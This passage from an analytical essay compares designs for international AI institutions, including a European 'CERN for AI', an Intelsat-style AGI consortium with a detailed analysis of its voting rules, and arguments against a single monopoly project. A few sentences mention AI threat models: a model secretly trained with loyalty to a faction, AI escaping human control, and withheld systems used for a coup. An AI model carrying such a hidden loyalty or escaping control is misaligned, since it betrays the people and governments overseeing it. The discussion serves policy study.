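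The other problem is who would approve the "Responsible Governance Plan", which would list events that trigger tighter control of the laboratory. For example, if the laboratory's models became much more dangerous, the plan might require wider security clearances or an additional vote before a release. Petropoulos and colleagues say in one passage that both the politicians and the Executive Director must approve the plan, and in another that the politicians could do so alone. The second version is clearly better, because the first would let the Executive Director veto new limits on their own power.

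They also do not list approving an annual budget among the politicians' duties. Budget approval gives the CERN Council a regular chance to influence the laboratory without interfering in any experiment. Without this power, politicians would have to rely on quarterly reports and the threat of replacing the Executive Director, which is a very crude form of control.

### Members, models and spare machines

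The founding members would be the EU countries, the other members of the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to work in the upper security tier. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. The laboratory could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to technology, or expel it for a serious breach such as passing on technology without permission.

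Petropoulos and colleagues propose three stages of release for the most advanced models, depending on how dangerous the models have become. The laboratory would start by publishing the weights so that small companies could build on them. Once publishing became too risky, it would license the weights to selected firms, which would help pay for its programmes in return. For models that raise extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and let customers use the models through its own service.

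Licensed weights would be hard to protect, even with strict security conditions, because several firms would hold copies and a thief would need to break into only one firm's computers.

The stages would also affect the laboratory's income. It would earn nothing directly from a model it gave away, some income from one it licensed, and possibly more than its programmes cost from one it offered as its own service. It would therefore have a financial reason to classify models as too dangerous to publish. Reddel and Pataki propose paying dividends from commercial models to a group of shareholders, which would strengthen this incentive. The Member Representative Board would have to approve important release decisions, but its members represent the governments that would share the profits.

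As a smaller source of income, the leadership would rent compute to private customers whenever the laboratory had more than it needed. Petropoulos and colleagues do not explain who would choose between customers or whether the laboratory's safety rules would apply to them. This omission would matter a good deal if a customer wanted to rent 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, because the laboratory would then be supplying the kind of company whose products it considers untrustworthy.

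### Whether politicians would stay out of project choice

Petropoulos and colleagues put politicians on the board instead of scientists, business leaders or EU officials because AI has become a matter of geopolitics. They argue that governments would look for less visible ways to influence a board that seemed neutral. They keep these politicians away from individual programmes because ministers would be tempted to support projects that help their own industries. They model this division on the European Space Agency, where a council of member states supervises strategy and a Director General runs operations.

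The rules would probably protect ordinary programmes. A minister who wanted a programme for the national car industry would have to convince a panel and a leadership that answer to all the members, and would find it hard to threaten the Executive Director without allies. Suppose that 33 countries join (the EU's 27, the three others in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada), with half of the votes allocated by investment and half split equally. A country that paid a quarter of the budget would have about 14% of the votes. If a major decision needed two-thirds of the votes, three such countries could block it, but they could not dismiss anyone by themselves.

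The separation would be much harder to maintain for the largest projects. A frontier training run could take up most of the laboratory's chips for a month or more, and the politicians must approve significant decisions about scaling. If they approved such a run, they would be choosing a project and making the other programmes wait. It seems right that elected governments should make this decision, but the experts would then be choosing only among projects that need a small share of the chips.

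The security tier creates the opposite problem. The leadership would assign it, apparently as an operational matter, yet the choice determines whether a partial member can take part at all. A country that had paid for five years of medical research might be shut out because a manager decided the work could also help someone make a biological weapon. Its government would be unlikely to accept this as a routine decision. An appeal to the Member Representative Board would be an obvious addition, although partial members have no vote there.

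Funding could also offer a way around the rule that governments may not choose programmes. Companies could pay for programmes that suit them in exchange for part of the intellectual property, so a government could encourage a national company to fund the one it wanted. Countries that host data centres might finance their own infrastructure, and a host that paid for a campus would expect some of the work to happen there. Petropoulos and colleagues see spreading lower-tier programmes across Europe as a way to satisfy more countries. It probably would, but it also gives every country a reason to care where the next programme goes.

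CERN can choose its research more easily than a shared AI laboratory could. Governments rarely gain more commercial or military advantage from one particle physics experiment than from another, so they have little reason to interfere. They would have strong reasons to care whether an AI laboratory worked on cyberattacks, drug discovery or factory robots.

### What the European Union has set up

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since used the comparison for its own plans, which has annoyed some of the people who had been asking for such a laboratory. Holger Hoos, a co-founder of CLAIRE, chairs the board of the network, now called CAIRNE. He and his deputy, Morten Irgens, accuse the Commission of "playing with words".

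They trace CERN's success to six attributes. Governments created it by treaty, which gives it legitimacy and financial stability. It takes only public money and is independent of companies, individual countries and organisations such as the Commission. Each member appoints a scientific delegate and a political one to the governing body. The funding is large and can support projects for decades. CERN brings its people and machines together in one place. Finally, scientists from every member country come to work there and later take what they learned home.

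The Commission's plans look quite different. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) listed the main ones in mid-September 2026. The EU was developing a network of AI Factories, which support AI research and innovation, and RAISE, a scheme to provide AI resources to scientists. It had also launched a call for up to seven much larger AI Gigafactories, with up to 10 billion euros of public money, and expected to attract at least 20 billion more. Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's AI for Science plans as largely a bundle of funding calls spread over the next few years.

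The Gigafactories are expected to get 30 billion euros, about what Juijn and colleagues wanted for their laboratory. Split evenly among seven sites, that would be a little over 4 billion each. If each site spent its whole share on data centres at the costs the Centre assumed, it would have the equivalent of roughly 170,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the capacity of the largest data centre in May 2026. Newer chips offer more computing power for the money, so the figure may be higher, but the companies will be buying newer chips too.

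EuroHPC is the EU's working system for sharing supercomputers. According to *Compute for Good*, its members in 2024 were the Commission, 35 countries and three private associations, and its budget for 2021 to 2027 was about 7 billion euros. Researchers and companies apply for computing time through calls, and experts assess the applications. The host countries distribute part of the time themselves. The expert assessment resembles the work of CERN's experiment committees, but EuroHPC's users pursue separate projects, and no joint laboratory plans a common programme. The Gigafactories were still at the call stage in September 2026, so they could not yet admit projects.

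The EU has therefore built some shared infrastructure, but Hoos and Irgens are right that it has not built a CERN. The Centre's design would not meet their standards either. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, the type of EU public-private partnership that EuroHPC already uses. The Centre would accept private money, might give the Commission a tie-breaking seat, and would have no scientists on its main board. Its first budget would last three years, and much of the research would take place away from the central site.

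They chose this legal form mainly for speed. EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, while CERN took almost four and a half years from the first proposal to full ratification, as Seifert recounts. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, about fivefold a year, the compute used for leading models would increase more than a thousandfold in the time CERN took. A treaty could still guarantee money for decades, but it would have to set the members' contributions without specifying the machines.

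A Joint Undertaking can also have trouble hiring. Petropoulos and colleagues report that EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require, and that it failed to recruit as many staff as it wanted, with only 36 at the end of 2023. They propose more flexible rules from the start, which a laboratory competing with OpenAI for researchers would need.

### A public AI system for scientists

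Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, wants a CERN for AI with a narrower purpose, which is to provide publicly funded frontier AI systems for academic research. He wrote the proposal for the mathematician Terence Tao's blog after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Every researcher would have free basic access, and those who needed large amounts of compute or many AI agents working together would apply for it.

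He gives several reasons not to leave this to companies. Scientists sometimes work with confidential data, and even their conversations with an AI system may contain unpublished ideas that a later system could reproduce. Companies also gain from announcing spectacular results quickly, whereas a field needs time to check and understand them. Koukoulopoulos mentions Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years making the first improvement in more than a decade to a record on the gaps between prime numbers. Others surpassed her result within days with the help of AI.

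His remaining objection is that access is unequal. The companies give access to their strongest models only to people they employ or choose to work with, no matter how much others are willing to pay. He accepts that a public system could not stop companies from pursuing scientific results, but he thinks it would give scientists an independent alternative.

This proposal is mostly about using finished models, which makes allocation simpler. Basic access needs no committee. A large request to run an existing model might take hours or days, so a short review would suit it better than the three-month test that Petropoulos and colleagues want for a multi-year programme. But the review would create a new risk of the kind that worries Koukoulopoulos, because applicants would have to describe unpublished ideas to experts in the same field. Scientists already take this risk when they apply for grants,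 but with AI a reviewer could act on a good idea within days.

The system would also need a model. If it ran one that companies had published or agreed to license, it could protect researchers' data, but the model would be weaker than the unreleased one that produced the Navier–Stokes result. To offer researchers a model that strong, the public body would have to train frontier models itself. Koukoulopoulos hopes that closer relations between Canada and the EU will help, and notes that Canada has committed 2 billion Canadian dollars to AI computing over five years. That is about 1.2 billion euros, or roughly 4% of what the Centre's researchers think a competitive laboratory would need in its first three years.

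## A joint venture with weighted votes: the Intelsat proposal

Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, funded itself, whereas a public laboratory needs governments to keep renewing its budget. Intelsat's members bought shares in the satellites, paid for the capacity they used, and received a return on their investment. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest this as a model for an AGI consortium in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world might prepare for much more advanced AI, published the paper.

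MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to use AGI mostly for commercial purposes. In that respect, Intelsat is a closer match than the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon, or CERN, which does basic science. They do not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model, or that a joint project is a good idea.

### How the United States came to share its satellites

The United States could have built the network alone. Its satellite technology was well ahead of everyone else's, and Comsat, the private company Congress set up in 1962 to organise the system, easily raised $200 million from investors. Other countries had put little pressure on the US government to share.

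According to MacAskill and Hadshar, it did so mainly for political reasons. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. The likely alternative was a private monopoly. The telephone company AT&T had announced plans for a global system in 1960, but most international calls were between America and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. Its design also needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations than a geostationary system, in which each satellite stays above the same point on the Earth. The American government pushed Intelsat towards geostationary satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar think an AI consortium would similarly give governments a chance to influence which kind of AI gets built.

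The negotiations took only two years. American officials kept the United Nations out of them, partly because they feared Soviet delays and partly because developing countries would have wanted one vote each. The European governments bargained as a bloc, and Washington insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. In August 1964 the governments signed an interim agreement that favoured the United States, in exchange for a promise to negotiate a permanent one. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

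### Votes under the interim agreement

Each member had a quota, which determined its share of the costs and its number of votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted very long domestic calls, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

MacAskill and Hadshar give the initial American quota as 60.1%, but the annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists it as 61.0%. Britain came next with 8.4%, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1% each. The 61.0% figure fits the rest of the agreement better. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% between them, and the original members' quotas would shrink in proportion. The United States would therefore always keep at least 83% of 61%, or 50.6% (MacAskill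 and Hadshar give 50.5%). If it had started with 60.1%, its share could have fallen just below half.

A committee of the larger members governed Intelsat. It was supposed to seek unanimous agreement and usually reached it. When it didn't, ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority of the votes, and the United States held enough votes to make them alone.

Fourteen kinds of decision passed only if the votes in favour exceeded the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the price of capacity, large contracts, launches, the financial terms for new members, and the fee that Comsat received for managing the system. The other members had only 39% of the votes between them, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States. But the United States also needed some European support, because Canada, Australia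 and Japan together had only 8.5%.

The same 8.5% appears in the rule for breaking a deadlock. If the committee had not made a decision within 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points for some of the fourteen matters: the type of satellite for global coverage, and the budgets, contracts and launches for the first phases of the network. The United States could then overrule all of Europe if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed. As soon as new members joined, those three countries' quotas would have shrunk and the United States would have needed a fourth partner.

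### Who could connect to the satellites

Intelsat owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, while national telephone companies and governments owned the ground stations that sent and received the calls. A new ground station needed permission to use the satellites. Granting that permission is the closest parallel in Intelsat's history to deciding who may use a consortium's computers.

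Under the interim agreement, the committee decided whether to approve each station, and had to consider the station's technical characteristics, how many stations could share a satellite, and international engineering standards. Setting general standards for stations was one of the fourteen protected matters, but approving a particular station was not, and the committee could rule on an application even if it had not agreed on any standards. So on paper, the United States could have admitted or refused any station by itself.

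Once the committee had approved a station, it was supposed to give the station enough capacity to meet demand, as far as was feasible, while taking the members' quotas into account. Users paid a standard rate. This works well when there is enough capacity for everyone who can pay, but an AI consortium would find it harder to apply because a single training run can occupy a whole data centre for weeks.

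The permanent agreement, opened for signature in 1971, took these powers away from the United States. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) had a Meeting of Signatories, made up of the governments or telephone companies that had invested, set the general rules for approving stations and dividing up capacity. Each signatory had one vote, regardless of its investment, and a rule needed two-thirds of those voting. A Board of Governors recommended these rules, wrote the detailed criteria and decided whether to approve stations that did not meet the usual standards.

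The board still had weighted votes, which now followed each member's actual use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, however few votes they had. With 40%, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed at least three other governors to block the second. A third body, the Assembly of Parties, gave each member country one vote on general policy and on amendments to the agreement.

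The American share continued to fall as other countries used the satellites more. Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act* puts it at 24% by the mid-1980s, still the largest on the board.

### What happened when members wanted their own satellites

The interim agreement committed its members to a single global system. MacAskill and Hadshar say this ruled out regional systems, although none of the agreement's articles explicitly bans them. Article XIV of the permanent agreement created a procedure for setting them up. A member that wanted separate satellites for domestic calls had to consult the Board of Governors about technical compatibility. For international traffic, it had to consult the Assembly of Parties, which also considered whether the new system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The answer had to come within six months and was only a recommendation. Satellites used solely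 for national security were exempt from the whole agreement.

The specific duty was to consult, and the agreement did not give the Assembly a veto. But another part of Article XIV required members to act consistently with the agreement's principles, so a lawyer could have argued that ignoring an unfavourable recommendation was a breach. The Assembly could expel a member that broke its obligations.

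The test came from the United States, where five companies applied to the telecommunications regulator, the FCC, between March 1983 and May 1984 to set up their own international satellite systems. In November 1984, President Reagan determined that such systems were "required in the national interest" and promised to consult Intelsat about those the regulator authorised (Reagan, 1984). *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) describes how a government that had once defended the single global system was now licensing its competitors.

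The FCC conditionally approved three of the applications in July 1985. Each company had to find at least one foreign authority that would permit its system and join the United States in consulting Intelsat. The FCC expected competition to lower prices and speed up innovation without doing Intelsat significant economic harm. Intelsat had already approved several separate systems, but the FCC found that it had done so case by case, without developing a test for how much harm was too much. The companies also had to wait for consultation because, under a provision printed in the U.S. Code (2011), officials could authorise additional satellites only after the United States had met its Article XIV obligations.

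One of the five applicants, Pan American Satellite, had a satellite in service by late 1991 and had ordered three more. Its chairman told the Los Angeles Times (1991), "in five years, the monopoly ends, period." He was roughly right. By the mid-1990s, according to the OECD, a European organisation served 44 countries, thirteen OECD members had domestic systems, and three private American companies were operating internationally. Fibre-optic cables had also taken much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

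Cheaper international calls were good for most people, so this history does not count against Intelsat as a satellite company. It matters for AI because the proposed consortium is supposed to have a monopoly, at least for a while. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade, but it had no power to stop a determined member from undermining it, and the member that had founded Intelsat did the most to end the monopoly.

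### MacAskill's version for AI

The 2025 report leaves the membership, votes and enforcement of an "Intelsat for AGI" for others to work out. MacAskill proposed answers himself in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He describes the paper as work in progress, does not currently plan to continue this line of research, and is sure many of the details are wrong. He wants a concrete version to exist in case political opinion changes suddenly and governments have to design a project quickly.

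He hopes mainly that a temporary monopoly would let the developers slow down or pause at dangerous moments, and that shared control would make it harder for the leading country to turn into a dictatorship. He only tentatively prefers a joint project to well-regulated private development, partly because the project would itself concentrate power. His draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, which is stricter than the usual definition because it includes physical work. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when someone had reached AGI.

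The joint venture would have nine founding countries. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite TSMC's importance, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members.

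The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained models above the legal limit without permission nor attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population. Countries and companies that joined later could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares, while companies would receive a share of the profits but no votes.

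Some of the smaller founders might not get a seat on the board of governors, which would be limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment. The eight founders other than the United States would share 15%, an average of less than 2% each. If they divided it according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%, and even the Netherlands, the home of ASML, would be close to the 1% threshold.

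The consortium would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, much as Comsat hired firms to build satellites. The consortium would own the resulting models. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Shutdown switches and divided model weights would be intended to discourage the United States from seizing everything.

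Under Intelsat's 1964 rules, when bids were equally good, Comsat was supposed to spread contracts among the members roughly in proportion to their quotas. MacAskill's draft has no equivalent of this useful rule. All three of the AI companies he names have American owners, so most of the development money would probably go to the United States, which would already have most of the votes.

He also wants the consortium to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra risk is worth taking because a project far ahead of its rivals can stop without being overtaken. He thinks the consortium should start fairly soon, since on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments might balk at paying several times that. His approach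 to scaling is nearly the opposite of MAGIC's rule that safety must be shown before anything larger is built.

### What other developers could still do

MacAskill describes the restriction on outside developers in three ways. In his summary, the members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In a longer table, they agree only to stop training frontier models for AI research and development. The draft treaty's version is the most precise and the most permissive. It allows a member to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the consortium approves and if inspectors can check that the model will not be able to automate a meaningful part of AI research.

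No training run listed by Epoch AI has reached 10^27 FLOP, so companies in member countries could keep selling their existing models, but many of their new models would soon need approval.

The draft also restricts access to chips, which could affect far more people. It lists the right to buy "frontier chips", defined as H100s or better, among the benefits reserved for members. A country that stayed out but respected the training limit would get some of the profits, paid access to models the consortium chose to release, and permission to trade in products developed with AI. But it apparently could not buy even H100s. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

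This makes the chip rule much stricter than the training rule. A university in a non-member country might want a few hundred H100s to train a medical model using a tiny fraction of 10^27 FLOP. The training rule would not affect the university, but the chip rule would prevent it from buying the chips. MacAskill may intend this as an incentive to join, and many governments could avoid the problem by joining, since membership is open to any country that invests and accepts the rules.

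Intelsat had a rule for allocating satellite capacity, but the consortium would have no comparable rule for its own machines. If it hired two companies, someone would have to divide the chips between them, and the draft does not specify who.

### Which decisions need two-thirds

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them with its 52%. "Major decisions" would need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty lists nine:

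- which company to hire to develop AGI
- limits on the values and behaviour that developers give the AI, for example a rule that it must not be loyal to a single country or person
- when to deploy a model
- whether to transfer intellectual property, and the right to sell products based on it, to private companies
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to exclude a country or company that is willing to invest and follow the rules
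- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the consortium's agreements

The members would also need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which would specify the safety measures required as models became more capable. This would give the other countries some influence over training inside the project, even though individual training runs are not on the list.

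In 1964, the United States needed allied support to set Intelsat's budget, the price of capacity and any call for extra money. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States could apparently set the AGI consortium's budget by itself, although the other founders would pay for some of it.

A more serious omission from the draft's list of major decisions is permission for outside training runs. Any run above 10^27 FLOP would need approval from "Intelsat for AGI", and the consortium could change that limit as algorithms improve, but the draft doesn't specify a majority for either decision. As written, both would be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone. It could allow an American company to train a large model and refuse a German company permission to train the same one. It could also raise the limit shortly before its own companies reached it, or lower it so that a foreign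 competitor needed approval.

The draft treaty says that major decisions "include" the nine it lists, so the list may not be complete. Enforcement and a finding that a non-member has lost its good standing both need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore refuse permission by itself, but it would need support from other members to punish a country that went ahead anyway. This requirement would constrain the United States, but it would mostly help governments prepared to break the rules.

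MacAskill could fix this by adding the two decisions to the list. Copying the 1964 agreement more closely would also work reasonably well. Intelsat's committee needed allied support to set general standards for ground stations, but not to approve each station. The AI consortium could similarly require a two-thirds vote to change the limit or set the criteria that outside developers must meet, and leave individual approvals to a simple majority. Developers would need a way to appeal, because a member with 52% of the votes could otherwise apply good criteria unfairly.

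### What two-thirds would mean in practice

The two-thirds rule is supposed to stop the United States from making major decisions alone, but whether it would depends on how the consortium counts non-voting shares.

The draft does not specify whether the two-thirds needed for major decisions would be a proportion of all shares or only of voting shares. Most companies count only voting shares. If the venture did the same, and companies bought all of the last 23% as non-voting shares, the United States would have 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes and could pass any major decision by itself.

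If the consortium counted all the shares instead, a proposal would still need 66.7% of the original total. The United States and the eight other founders would together hold 67%, so without help from the countries sharing the reserved 10%, they could pass a major decision only if they were nearly unanimous. It is unclear whether those countries could vote. They would own shares, but many would not be members, and the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

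The table shows the main possibilities. It assumes that all the reserved shares vote or that none of them do.

| Who holds the last 23% | Do the reserved 10% vote? | What counts towards the total | US share of the vote | What the US needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | All shares | 52% | 14.7 points from others |
| Companies | Yes | All shares | 52% | 14.7 of the 25 points that other countries hold |
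| Companies | No | All shares | 52% | 14.7 of the 15 points that other founders hold |
| Countries | No | Voting shares only | 57.8% | 8.9 points from others |
| Companies | Yes | Voting shares only | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Companies | No | Voting shares only | 77.6% | Nothing |

Companies could produce this result by buying less than the full 23%. Once 22% of the shares had no vote, the United States' 52% would be two-thirds of the remaining 78%. If the reserved shares did not vote either, companies would need to own only 12%, about half of what was for sale.

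The problem could also arise on the first day. The consortium would sell the 23% in stages, so nobody would own it at first. If unsold shares did not count, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes and would keep a two-thirds majority until other countries had bought just over one percentage point. By then it might have chosen the company that would develop AGI.

The main text of MacAskill's note solves this problem with a second requirement, which the draft treaty omits, probably by accident. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would always need the support of five other founders, however the consortium counted the shares, and any four founders could block a proposal. New Zealand's consent would count as much as Germany's. Without this requirement, the limits on American power could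 disappear for reasons unrelated to what governments want.

The 1964 agreement avoided the problem more simply by setting a margin above the largest member's vote instead of a fixed percentage. The United States therefore needed 12.5 points from other countries whether it had 61% or 51%. MacAskill could use that rule too. Under any of these arrangements, the United States would keep a veto over major decisions unless its own share fell below a third.

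The American share of votes would also be more stable than it was in Intelsat. Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied votes to each member's use of the satellites, and the American share fell as other countries caught up. MacAskill's percentages are fixed until the members negotiate a permanent treaty, which they must do within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The fixed percentages would therefore apply during the years in which the consortium made its most important decisions.

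MacAskill and Hadshar point out a related difficulty. The United States accepted a weaker position later on because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. If it expected its lead in AI to grow, it would have less reason to promise a renegotiation.

### How far the comparison with satellites holds

Military value is probably the biggest difference between satellites and AGI. AGI could help with intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, so the United States would be less willing to share it, and its laws on exporting military technology might forbid sharing it. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that a consortium could still work with few members, perhaps only the Five Eyes countries, or with a small group of founders who had full access to the technology and a larger group who did not. They also suggest AI might make it easier to check that nobody was using the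 models for military purposes.

Limiting the membership would help, but MacAskill's later design goes beyond the Five Eyes. Four of his nine founders are outside the alliance, and he would like China to join as an ordinary member. Intelsat could also keep military technology separate, which would be much harder for an AI consortium. Armed forces built their own satellites, and the permanent agreement exempted them. The interim agreement excluded rocket technology from the inventions that members had to share, because the same rockets could carry nuclear weapons. With a general-purpose AI model, the same weights might be used to design a vaccine or plan a cyberattack. If the consortium exempted national security, members could train almost any model under that exemption.

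AGI would also bring much larger benefits than satellite communications. MacAskill and Hadshar cite estimates of about $23 billion for today's satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for AI, and AGI could in principle do all paid work. They argue that this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount. This is a good reason for Canada or the Netherlands to accept a small share, but it is less persuasive for the United States, which would be giving up 48% of the total and might care more about staying ahead of other countries than about becoming richer.

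Governments also have less control over AI than they had over satellites. American agencies developed much of the early satellite technology, and the government owned all the rockets, so not even AT&T could have launched a network without government help. Private companies own almost all AI chips today. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved because of AGI's cost, electricity needs, military importance and dangers, and because of worries about monopoly. They say they do not know when this will happen, and that a joint project may be harder to run unless governments can hire experts quickly.

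MacAskill's design partly deals with this by giving companies reasons to cooperate. They could win contracts, train larger models than they could afford alone, and buy shares. But a company that did not win a contract would lose the right to train its largest models without permission, and might get little in return. Comsat, by contrast, never had to take over satellites that a competitor was already operating.

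The last difference makes a consortium more attractive. In the 1960s, European governments considered building a rival to the American system but realised they lacked the technology. The United States now depends on ASML and TSMC for its AI chips, and some of the best researchers come from other countries. MacAskill and Hadshar think this gives its allies more bargaining power and the United States more to gain from an agreement, though the negotiations might take longer than two years. The allies would be in a stronger position if Taiwan negotiated with them, but MacAskill's plan does not include Taiwan among the founders.

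## The case against a joint project

MacAskill's plan would give one organisation a monopoly on building AGI, at least for a few years, and give one country 52% of the organisation's votes. MAGIC's monopoly would be stricter and could last much longer. Critics of such projects worry that a monopolist would have no rivals to expose or restrain it. They also worry that approval by many governments could make central control look legitimate even if one government exercised most of it, and that an organisation that controlled all advanced AI might end up governing the world.

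A joint project could resolve one of these worries without resolving another. For example, a consortium whose members shared power equally would deserve much of its legitimacy, but it would still have no rivals.

### What competitors do for everyone else

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) has the most detailed argument about rivals. It examines what would happen if all the leading Western AI projects merged into one, probably in close partnership with the American government. Most of the argument also applies to a multinational consortium, though the two are not quite the same.

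Competing developers check each other partly because their engineers understand the technology and have a motive to publicise a rival's misconduct. Forethought worries, for example, about a "secret loyalty", where somebody trains a model to serve a particular person or faction without telling anyone. Experts at another company might notice this when they tested the model. If all the experts worked for the same project, fewer people outside it would have the skill to find the problem.

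Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, because a company that holds one back risks losing customers to one that doesn't. The public can therefore usually buy something close to the best AI available. A single project could withhold its strongest systems indefinitely. If a small group inside the project or the government wanted to seize power, it would have AI systems that nobody else could match. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation would increase the risk of a coup in the United States.

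Companies are under pressure to sell, but less than this suggests. As Koukoulopoulos complains, they already withhold their strongest models from most customers. Competition limits how long a company can do this but doesn't prevent it.

Forethought's other concern is that a single project would get more help from the US government and become less independent of it, because the President can pay close attention to one AI project but not to ten. This is more of a problem for a national project than for a consortium, where other governments would also be watching, but it would not disappear if the United States had most of the votes and half of the data centres.

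Rules could replace some of what competition does. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Forethought wanted more work on such rules but had found no plan that looked nearly strong enough. Without the threat of going out of business that makes companies compete, a monopoly would follow its charter only as long as somebody could force it to.

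### What a merger would do to the race

The main argument for a single project is that it would end the race between developers, which tempts them to neglect safety. Forethought agrees that Western developers would race less but expects only a modest benefit, because regulators could slow a race between private companies and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

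A joint project's effect on competition with China is hard to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen its lead, and a developer with a longer lead can pause without losing it. But China might pool its own chips in response, try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of new chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop shortly before reaching AGI.

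A joint project could also be either more or less secure than several smaller ones. It would have fewer systems to defend and could call on government experts, but it would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it might even have more staff and buildings to protect than the smaller projects combined.

Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because of the concentration of power. This guess depends heavily on how dangerous AI itself is. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% should care much more about the ability to pause and might accept a monopoly to get it. Miotti, who calls superintelligence an extinction risk, disagrees with Forethought about the danger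 as much as about institutions.

Some people think the argument is pointless because AI development will centralise anyway. Training runs may become so expensive that only one project can afford them, or the leading project may use its own AI to improve faster than others can keep up. Forethought disagrees, arguing that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

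Forethought suggests stopping the leading developer from pulling away by making it sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving tenfold every two years, effective compute grows about sixteenfold a year, so a tenfold gap is a lead of about ten months. That seems a tolerable limit at the current pace, but ten months would matter a great deal if AI were rapidly improving itself. The rule would also make powerful models easier to steal, because several companies would hold copies.

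### Whether the public would trust any monopolist

Within weeks of MAGIC's publication, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, wrote about it in "My techno-optimism", an essay responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He objected that many plans for making AI safe would give a few people enormous power and rely on them to use it well. He saw the same flaw in OpenAI's board, which had just tried to dismiss Sam Altman. He complained that five unaccountable people had made a huge decision using secret information and then refused to explain it.

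He tested this by polling his followers on three social media platforms. He asked whether they would rather have a single organisation monopolise advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran the question with a company, a government and a multinational body as the monopolist. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

The polls are weak evidence about the general public. Buterin admits they were small, and people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency probably distrust central authority more than most. The question also doesn't describe MAGIC very well. Hausenloy and colleagues want to delay advanced AI for everyone outside the consortium and make the consortium itself go slowly, so their proposal combines the two answers. Even so, the multinational monopolist lost on all three platforms, which should concern governments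 that hope an international body would reassure people.

Buterin is nearly as sceptical about leaving AI to many competing companies. The share of the Ethereum network run by its leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but this took years of deliberate effort to prevent any one program from running most of the network. He expects competition between AI developers to be less stable, because the strongest AI might improve itself and leave the others behind.

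### Approval as a source of power

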